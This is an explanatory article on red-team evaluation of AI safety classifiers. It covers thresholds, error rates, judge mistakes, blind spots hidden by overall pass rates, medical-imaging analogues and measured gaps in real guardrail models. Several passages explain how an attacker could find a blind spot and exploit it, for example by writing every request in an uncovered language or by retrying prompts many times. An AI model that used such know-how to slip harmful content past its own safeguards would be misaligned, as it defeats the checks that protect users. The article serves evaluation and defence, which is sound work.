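# Blind spots in red-team tests of AI safety classifiers

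## Safety classifiers and how red teams test them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as harmful or acceptable. Many developers call it a "guardrail model". Depending on the label, the system can block the exchange, send it to a different model or put it in front of a reviewer. These systems are mostly chatbots and agents that run on large language models. The classifiers are usually language models too, often smaller ones, which a developer has trained further on labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two that anyone can download.

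The main model normally has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests, so the classifier is a second layer of protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this layering defence in depth. It rates input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that some attacks still get past them.

Red-team tests are the usual way to measure how much harmful input gets past a safety classifier. People or programs try to get harmful inputs past the classifier, and the result is usually a single percentage, the share of those inputs it caught. A classifier can catch a high percentage overall and still have a blind spot, a kind of harmful input that it misses far more often than the rest.

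### What a classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, tests input classifiers. If the classifier labels a question unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal; otherwise the question goes to the main model. An output classifier reads the answer instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one at the AI company Anthropic that scores the answer piece by piece as the main model writes it and cuts it off once the score crosses a limit.

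Some answers look harmless until they are read with the user's request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, though one would expect the rate to fall. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds a fourth kind of text to check. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers, with separate error rates for each.

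### From a score to a decision

A classifier produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system flags anything that scores at or above a chosen threshold. In the classifiers that *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines, the last step is a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number z to a score between 0 and 1.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful inputs (a miss is a harmful input that it labels acceptable) but also flag more acceptable ones, which are false positives. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that invites a false positive: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A classifier that has learned to associate the word "bomb" with harm may give this prompt a middling score, so the student would get an answer at a threshold of 0.8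 and a refusal at 0.3. A vaguely worded request from someone planning to use an actual bomb may get the same score, and then no threshold can block that request without also blocking the student's.

Developers balance missed attacks against false positives in different ways. One method in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, the Youden index, picks the threshold that maximizes the sum of two shares, harmful inputs flagged and acceptable inputs let through. Another sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful case received, which catches every known case but would miss any other harmful input that scored lower. Sharma and colleagues capped the false positives, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that cap. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.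 *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) derives one of its thresholds from legitimate replies alone, by a rule fixed before data collection. Fixing the rule in advance is good practice, because a threshold chosen after seeing the test results will make those results look better than they should.

Making a classifier stricter can make it refuse more harmless requests. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. Their later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, after they recalibrated the thresholds and trained the classifier on many more examples of harmless content. Changing a threshold reduces either misses or false positives at the expense of the other, while better training can reduce one without increasing the other.

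The downside of a flag also depends on what it triggers. Cunningham and colleagues later put a classifier that needs little compute in front of a more accurate one. A flag from the first classifier triggers a check by the second, not a refusal, so they could let the first flag about 10% of all traffic. At OpenAI, a flag on suspicious biological content blocks the answer and starts an automated review, with human reviewers where needed, according to the company's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

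### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer wants to release a classifier that checks requests. Company policy requires it to flag at least 95% of the harmful prompts in a red-team test. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts, and the classifier flags 1,960. The developer also runs the classifier on 10,000 acceptable prompts, and it flags 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
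| Harmful prompts | 1,960 | 40 (misses) | 2,000 |
| Acceptable prompts | 50 (false positives) | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 1,960 / 2,000, or 98%. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it fails to flag, here 40 / 2,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags, here 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. The pass rate is recall measured over a whole red-team test set, so this classifier's pass rate is 98%, above the required 95%.

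Recall and the pass rate are the same fraction, but separate terms are useful because recall can refer to all the harmful requests a classifier will ever receive, and nobody knows that number. The pass rate is measured on a chosen set of prompts.

On a busy service, even a false positive rate of 0.5% produces many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates in the table, the classifier catches 98 of the 100 but also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so roughly one flag in fifty is correct. Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct precision. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, it depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

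Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. *ExpGuard* (2026) therefore reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the first version of Llama Guard catches 37.8% of the harmful prompts in the paper's financial, medical and legal test set. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation service blocks 46% of the harmful medical questions, with a false positive rate near zero. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models in *TRACE*, misses 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 9.11% of safe ones.

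Many papers combine the errors into one figure, the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a given threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports F1 at a threshold of 0.5 along with a measure that averages over all thresholds, on the ground that developers often don't know in advance how common harmful inputs will be. A classifier's score can depend heavily on its setting. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from Alibaba with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Controversial inputs count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On a public prompt set called Aegis, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, the order reverses, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for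 what counts as unsafe.

### The classifier and the system around it

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the attacker a harmful answer. It measures the whole system, while a pass rate measures only the classifier. An attempt can fail because the classifier flags it or because the main model refuses. Suppose the main model refuses 30 of the 40 prompts that got past the classifier in the example. Ten of the 2,000 attacks then succeed, so the attack success rate is 0.5%, although the classifier's miss rate is still 2%.

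Reports on safeguards often give only the attack success rate for the whole system, which makes it hard to tell how well the classifier itself performs. Sharma and colleagues tried machine-written attacks on a safety-trained model, and 86% succeeded. With classifiers added, fewer than 5% did. This comparison is a fair measure of what the classifiers contributed, because the main model stayed the same. They also replayed a sample of prompts from human testers. Only about 16% of these succeeded against a model with no safety training. Safety training lowered the figure to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% is surprisingly low, because a model that refuses almost nothing should fail almost every time. They think the testers had probably reworded their questions so much that the meaning changed. Most of these attacks would have failed with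 no safeguard in place, so the final 0.5% makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Forms of red-team test

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found this definition very vague because it leaves open who should test, with what resources, and how they should report. Developers use the term for at least four different kinds of test.

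The test that takes the least work uses a fixed prompt set. Researchers collect, label and publish harmful and acceptable prompts, and any developer can run a classifier on the whole set in an afternoon. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses several common sets, including HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and ToxicChat. Developers can compare results because they use the same prompts, but the prompts don't change as attackers adopt new methods.

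Paid human testers adapt as they work. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers were either hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security or medicine, or crowdworkers and visitors to a live event. The specialists had few limits on their time and sometimes had access to a version of the model without guardrails. The crowdworkers and visitors had limited time and worked mostly on topics where it was easy to succeed.

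A bug bounty pays participants for results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places red-teaming before a system's release and bounties after it, but a bounty can also come earlier. Sharma and colleagues ran one on a prototype, inviting 405 people and offering up to $15,000 per report.

In automated generation, a language model or another program writes the attacks, so testers can produce many of them quickly. For one test, Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 attempts from techniques they had kept out of the classifier's training data. They first removed prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer even from an unprotected model, a sensible precaution given what happened with the human testers' prompts.

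### From verdicts to one number

A judge, either a person or a model, decides what counts as harmful. The judge labels each prompt before a test of a classifier that reads requests. In a test of a whole system, the judge reads each answer afterwards and decides whether the attack succeeded. Human judges are slow, so models do much of this work. Sharma and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a list of key details from an unprotected model's answer. For the bounty, they counted an attack as successful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score.

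Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the judge's mistakes change the measured attack success rate. Let *a* be the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is, on average, *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). In their illustration, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The formula gives these rates if the judge has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first system, and *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second.

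Labels on prompts are sometimes wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule. A test using the original labels would count two misses against a classifier that correctly allowed those last two prompts.

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked, and researchers differ on how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first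 method could pick the best of 392 answers per prompt, while the second had one answer.

The running example avoids this problem because each of the 2,000 prompts goes to the classifier once, gets one decision and counts equally. The classifier flags 1,960 of them, or 98%.

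## What a blind spot is and how an overall pass rate hides it

Suppose a reviewer reads the 40 harmful prompts that the classifier in the running example missed. Twenty are in Welsh, and the test set contains no other Welsh prompts. The other 20 have nothing obvious in common. The classifier missed every harmful prompt in Welsh, yet its overall pass rate is still 98%, above the required 95%.

### The definition

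A region is a set of inputs that share a describable property, such as a topic, a language, a format or a combination of these. A blind spot is a region of harmful inputs where the classifier's miss rate is far above its overall miss rate. The miss rate for the Welsh prompts is 100%, compared with 2% overall.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use almost the same definition for image classifiers. They define a blind spot as a set of images that share a concept people can recognise, and on which the classifier does much worse than on the remaining images. Comparing a region with the remaining inputs instead of all inputs makes little difference when the region is small. The example classifier misses 1% of the prompts that are not in Welsh and 2% of all prompts, and both rates are far below the 100%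 it misses in Welsh. The choice matters more for a large region, because its misses raise the overall rate more.

There is no agreed threshold for "far above", and it should probably depend on the harm. A miss rate of 6% against an overall 2% would be serious for questions about nerve agents and much less so for insults. The definition covers only harmful inputs, so it excludes describable clusters of false positives, such as when a classifier flags every harmless question about chemistry.

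### Failures that are easy to confuse with it

The 20 misses that are not in Welsh are scattered errors. Each is as serious as a Welsh miss, but knowing about one does not help predict the next. An attacker can't exploit them systematically, and a developer can't easily collect training examples to fix them.

An adversarial input is a prompt that someone has reworded until the classifier misses it. If a small further change makes the classifier flag it again, the tester has found an isolated failure. The input is evidence of a blind spot only if other prompts that share some property with it also get through.

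A universal jailbreak is a single way of presenting requests that gets harmful answers to many different questions. It has to defeat the whole system, including the main model's refusals, whereas a blind spot involves only the classifier. A user can also hit a blind spot without using a trick, for example by asking a harmful question in Welsh because they speak Welsh. The two can overlap, because prompts that use the same jailbreak share a format, and a shared format is enough to make them a region.

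Drift is a change over time in what people send. Suppose Welsh grows from 1% of harmful requests to 5%. The classifier still catches the same share of harmful requests in each language, but its overall recall falls from 98% to 94%. A developer who tracks only the overall figure might conclude that the classifier got worse, even though the blind spot was there from the start.

The hardest case to distinguish from a blind spot is a dispute over what the policy forbids. The ten political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reread came from a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts in 16 categories. Its adult-content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscriptions. No reasonable reading of the providers' rules forbids answering these. Yet the study that introduced the prompts reported success rates as high as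 80% to 94% in categories such as this one, without using any attack method. Statistically, such a category looks just like a blind spot, because the prompts share a topic, the measured miss rate is very high, and new prompts of the same kind would give the same result. Only someone who compares the prompts with the policy can tell that the system was right to answer.

### Regions drawn after the fact

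The definition has a loophole. If the 40 misses are themselves treated as a region, the miss rate in that region is 100%, so every imperfect classifier would have a blind spot.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in fairness research, where the groups consist of people instead of prompts. They point out that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to a group defined as exactly the people it misclassified. They regard this as overfitting, which means fitting a rule to chance features of one sample. To avoid it, they consider only groups that a limited class of rules can pick out from stated attributes. If the class is simple enough, a gap measured on a large sample will be close to the true gap in the population.

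A blind spot in a safety classifier must be a region that can be described, which largely distinguishes it from a list of individual misses. "Harmful requests in Welsh", unlike "the 40 prompts we missed", covers prompts that nobody has written yet. But a sufficiently detailed description can fit almost any list. If a reviewer described the misses as "requests of 30 to 45 words that mention a city and end without a question mark", it would be hard to tell from the description alone whether they formed a region or shared those features by accident.

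The better check is whether the classifier fails again on new examples from the same region. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gets about 90% of images of zebras with people right. A search for errors might return only the 10% it got wrong, and a reader would then believe that the classifier fails on every such image. New images of zebras with people would show that it gets most of them right.

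A tester who checks many regions will find some that look like blind spots only by chance. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful prompts at random, so that it has no blind spots, and a tester checks 1,000 regions with ten prompts each. Each region has about a 1.6% chance of two or more misses, so around 16 regions will show a miss rate of at least 20% by luck alone. On new prompts from those regions, the average miss rate would return to about 2%. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier attempt to audit all possible subgroups, which they say creates a severe multiple-testing problem.

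Luck can't explain why the classifier missed all 20 Welsh prompts, even if the reviewer tried thousands of groupings. If each prompt independently had a 2% chance of slipping through, the probability of missing all 20 would be about 1 in 10^34. A reviewer should still collect new Welsh prompts, because "Welsh prompts" may be the wrong description of what the classifier misses. All 20 may have been unusually short, and the classifier may miss short prompts in any language. Or the description may be too narrow, if the classifier also misses Breton and Irish.

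Medical researchers have had to separate such overlapping explanations. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines classifiers that read mammograms. The classifiers missed more abnormalities in images with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the visible structure of the breast tissue, even after adjusting for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses. An audit that recorded only patients' race and age could not have linked the misses to architectural distortion.

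### The arithmetic of the average

Overall recall is a weighted average. If region *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the harmful inputs and the classifier flags a share *r*ᵢ of that region, then

overall recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where the regions do not overlap and their shares add up to 1. The running example has two regions.

| | Prompts | Share of set | Flagged | Recall | Share × recall |
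|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 20 | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 1,980 | 99% | 1,960 | 98.99% | 98% |
| Whole set | 2,000 | 100% | 1,960 | 98% | 98% |

If the developer completely fixed the total failure on Welsh, the pass rate would rise from 98% to 99%. Fixing the 20 scattered errors instead would also give 99%, so a developer looking only at the pass rate would have no reason to prefer one repair to the other.

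The classifier can meet the company's 95% bar while missing every prompt in a region that makes up 5% of the test set, or 100 prompts, if it catches everything else. Under the same condition, a region in which it catches half of the prompts could make up 10% of the set. With its actual recall of 98.99% elsewhere, the limit for a wholly missed region is about 80 prompts. If the observed pass rate is 98%, a wholly missed region can't make up more than 2% of the test set. But that limit applies only to the test set, where Welsh may be much rarer than in the requests the service receives.

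Averaging over one property at a time can also hide a failure on a combination of properties. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population divided equally by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so checking race and sex separately shows perfect balance, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man. A safety classifier could likewise have the same recall in two languages, and the same recall for questions and for stories, while missing every story in one of the languages. This extreme pattern is invented, but milder versions occur with real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that in later experiments common fairness methods often satisfied the constraint on each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations.

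A region may also be too rare to appear in the test. If it makes up 0.1% of harmful inputs, the probability that 2,000 randomly drawn prompts all fall outside it is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. If it makes up 0.01%, the probability is about 82%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one prompt from the 0.1% region needs about 3,000 prompts.

Even 3,000 prompts is a low standard, because a single prompt from a region gives almost no information about the classifier's miss rate there. There may also be many rare regions. If there are ten separate ones, each with a share of 0.1%, a random test of 2,000 prompts has a roughly 77% chance of omitting at least one. If the test does include two prompts from such a region and the classifier misses both, the pass rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

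All of this assumes random sampling, which makes most red-team tests look better than they are. People usually build test sets by writing prompts under headings. If nobody on the team thought of Welsh, the probability of omitting it is 100%, and adding another 10,000 prompts under the same headings won't change that.

### "It passed, so it is safe"

A developer who infers from the 98% pass rate that the classifier will stop nearly all harmful requests assumes four things: the test prompts represent the inputs that matter, misses are spread evenly, the judge's verdicts are correct, and nobody deliberately targets a weak region. The conclusion is reasonable if all four hold, but any of them can fail while the pass rate stays at 98%.

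Chouldechova and colleagues compare a red-team result with a clinical trial, which is a useful way to examine whether the prompts are representative. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% on the old one do, those figures describe the trial's participants. Whether the new treatment is better for future patients depends on whether the participants resemble them. Similarly, an attack success rate estimates a probability in some wider population of attacks. To define that population, a tester has to specify what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and what conditions the attackers work under, including their knowledge and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model and find that red-team studies seldom provide one.

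Whoever wrote the test set usually sets the weights in the average. In the 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, each of the 16 categories had ten prompts, so every category had the same weight regardless of how often people make such requests. If the developer in the running example had included 200 Welsh prompts among the 2,000, the same classifier would have scored about 89% and failed the test. The pass rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the mix of prompts. Even a mix that matched real traffic might be the wrong one, since a rare kind of request can cause most of the harm.

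The premise that misses are spread evenly is the easiest to reject. It would need evidence, because classifiers learn from examples and will probably do worse on content they have hardly seen than on content they have seen thousands of times. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guardrail models, the models' average F1 score on prompts based on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

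Errors by the judge can conceal a blind spot completely. Suppose the person or model that labelled the test set does not understand Welsh and marks the 20 Welsh prompts as acceptable. The set now has 1,980 prompts labelled harmful, the classifier flags 1,960 of them, and its pass rate rises to 99%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge model sometimes refused to grade an answer, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence.

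The remaining premise is that nobody deliberately uses the kinds of prompts the classifier misses. That might be fair for accidental harm, but it is a strange assumption about attackers. If the classifier misses every harmful Welsh prompt and catches 98.99% of the rest, its overall recall depends on how much of the harmful traffic is in Welsh.

| Share of harmful requests in Welsh | Overall recall |
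|---|---|
| 1% (as in the test) | 98.0% |
| 5% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

An attacker who sends half of the requests in Welsh halves the recall, and one who sends all of them in Welsh reduces it to zero. The classifier is the same in every row. An attacker doesn't need to know about the gap in advance. Someone who tried prompts at random from the test's mix would need about 50 attempts on average to get one past the classifier, and half of the prompts that got through would be in Welsh. A developer can make this search harder by closing accounts that trigger several flags, but one person who finds the gap can tell others.

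*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a defence for systems that look up documents before they answer. An attacker can plant false documents for such a system to find. The defence completely stopped a fixed attack on two document collections. It gave no measurable protection against an attack that adapted to it, and on one collection the defended system did worse than a system with no defence. The numbers don't carry over to safety classifiers, but using a fixed test to predict how a classifier will do against a live opponent relies on the same inference.

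Harmful requests can also concentrate in a blind spot even when nobody is trying to exploit it. A person who speaks mainly Welsh will write mainly in Welsh, so the classifier's recall for that user is consistently close to zero. An average over all users doesn't show this.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known demonstration that classifiers that detect disease in X-rays can perform well on average and still have a dangerous gap. A training label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and call for different care. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subsets like these, and warns that overall measures "can be dominated by larger subsets".

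They looked for such subsets in three ways. In one, a radiologist listed subclasses in advance and labelled the test images with them. In another, a radiologist looked for a pattern in the classifier's errors. In the third, a clustering program grouped images automatically.

The listing method found weak subsets in a hip-fracture classifier that performed very well overall. The classifier caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist called subtle. Cervical fractures were an eighth of the cases but, by these figures, accounted for about seven of the roughly twelve misses. The classifier still caught most of them, but it missed them at more than four times its overall rate, which a hospital would want to know.

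The chest-drain result is more alarming. It concerns pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not.

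AUC, the performance measure used here, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published figure for this type of model. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases.

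The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the chest drains used to treat pneumothorax as well as the condition itself. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so a hospital most needs help finding untreated cases, which can be fatal. A hospital that bought the classifier because of its overall score would get less help with these cases than with those already treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four causes of such gaps: a subset may be rare, its labels may be poor, its distinguishing features may be subtle, or the classifier may rely on something that often accompanies the disease, such as the drain. Several causes can act together, and because rarity need not be one of them, a team that searches only rare inputs can miss a blind spot. In a set of limb and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware,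 which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The signs of degenerative joint disease are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

Each of these causes has a plausible counterpart in text. A classifier that has learned to react to alarming words, such as "bomb" in the earlier school test example, may miss a dangerous request written in calm technical language, much as the X-ray classifier missed a pneumothorax when there was no tube. Testers can use this analogy to decide where to look, but it isn't evidence that any particular safety classifier has the fault.

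The drain problem also appeared in X-rays from another hospital. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran a public version of the same type of classifier, CheXNet, on X-rays from a hospital in Munich. One collection had 1,476 images with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without. When they compared pneumothoraces without a drain against healthy lungs with a drain, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, so the classifier was close to guessing. When they compared pneumothoraces with a drain against healthy lungs without one, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. These pairings were deliberately extreme and exaggerate the gap a hospital would see. Their emergency-room X-rays, none of which contained a drain, give a fairer figure. On those, the classifier's AUC was 0.72, while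 a group of trainee radiologists reached 0.96.

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) later found better results with a commercial classifier, tested on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. The classifier's training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. For ordinary pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for images without a drain. The study tested four subgroups for each of two forms of the disease, and the classifier was never worse than its overall result by the study's margin of 0.05. The largest fall, to 0.968, was for patients lying down or half upright. Position was also the only subgroup property missing from the training labels, which may explain the fall, although a pneumothorax is harder to see in those positions anyway.

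The result calls for caution because only 65 of the 166 ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The company that sells the classifier also funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two, which adds some credibility. It is reasonable to conclude that detailed labels may prevent a blind spot, but finding this out required measuring the subgroup because the overall AUC could not have shown it.

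The subgroups that people think to record may not be the ones where a classifier does worst. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) grouped chest X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, and separately with a program that looked for similar images. The program formed its groups on one set of images, and the researchers measured accuracy on another. Most of the program's groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were below 60%. None of the groups based on recorded attributes scored that low. In a second dataset, of skin lesions, one group had an accuracy of 5%, but almost all of the errors were false alarms, because 721 of the group's 738 images were benign.

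Medicine has partly acted on this. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, results for subsets of patients and images are an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### What the overall rate is good for

The overall pass rate is still useful. A developer with three candidate classifiers has to choose one, and a single candidate will rarely be best in all 50 regions. The overall ranking may also be fairly reliable. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, sorts attacks into five groups, and models that did well overall generally did well within each group too. The level of failure did change between groups. In the most successful group of attacks, the failure rates were 28% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% for Mistral Large 3. The benchmark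 tests agents, but its recommendation to report both overall and group results seems right for classifiers too.

An overall rate also rests on far more data. Suppose a new version of the classifier misses two percentage points more than the old one in every region. That is 40 extra misses in the full set of 2,000 prompts, which a developer will notice, but less than half a miss in a region of 20 prompts. Seah and colleagues had the same problem. Their classifier appeared slightly better in two subgroups of tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, than it did overall. They attribute this odd result to the small number of cases, 49 in all.

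False positives are another reason to watch the overall results. A developer could close the Welsh gap by flagging everything in Welsh, but if 2% of acceptable requests are in Welsh, the false positive rate over all acceptable requests would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Dozens of such fixes, each of which looks good in its own region, could make the product unusable.

The strongest argument for a single number is that it allows comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues criticize this use most. They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. Comparing a rate based on one answer per prompt with a rate based on the best of 392 fails the first condition. Larger samples would make both estimates more precise, but the two rates would still estimate different quantities.

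They also showed in an experiment how an average can mislead even when everyone uses the same prompts. They gave 100 harmful prompts to versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and varied the settings that control how random the model's answers are. The share of single answers that were harmful stayed at about 20% at nearly all settings. But as the answers became more random, the harmful ones were spread over more prompts, so the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose considerably.

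Suppose 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether an attacker tries each prompt once or 49 times. If each of the 100 prompts instead succeeds one time in five, the rate for one try is still 20%, but almost every prompt will succeed at least once in 49 tries. The two systems have the same average for a single try, but their relative safety depends on how many times an attacker can try.

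Repetition may explain much of the success that researchers credit to clever attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model the 160 plain prompts, with no attack method, and collected 50 answers to each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The published baseline for plain prompts was 31%, based on one try. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between plain prompts and the best attack is much smaller than that baseline suggests.

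Their criticism applies to red-teaming as measurement. They accept that testers often aim instead to prove that some failure exists and to bring up problems nobody had thought of, which doesn't require a rate. If the classifier misses twenty harmful Welsh prompts and then misses a fresh batch as well, that establishes the blind spot regardless of the results on the other 1,980 prompts.

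## Uneven detection in today's safety classifiers

The Welsh gap in the running example is invented, but tests from 2025 and 2026 found large gaps in real classifiers. Their size often depends on how the researchers counted, and in one prominent case the parties disagree about whether the gap mattered.

### Public prompts and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were newly written by Young. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

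These figures are accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful and acceptable, that a model labels correctly. Accuracy can be a poor guide to recall here because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful (93%), compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones (62%). A model that labels nearly every prompt acceptable will be right about most of the 500 acceptable public prompts, but the new set contains only ten acceptable prompts. Its accuracy will therefore be much lower on the new set even if its recall is the same.

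The published totals are enough to work out recall within a narrow range. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If those 49 included all ten acceptable prompts, it flagged 39 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29%. If they included none, it flagged 49, or 36%. Subtracting these results from the model's totals for the whole test gives its recall on the public prompts. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but its accuracy figures fit the stated total of 1,445.)

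| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell by somewhere between 53 and 62 percentage points on new prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it flagged about one in five harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian flagged about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well their performance holds up on them. The conclusion does not hold for recall in at least Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite-Guardian. Under the recommendation,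 Llama Guard 3 8B would also rate well even though it misses nearly four in five harmful prompts.

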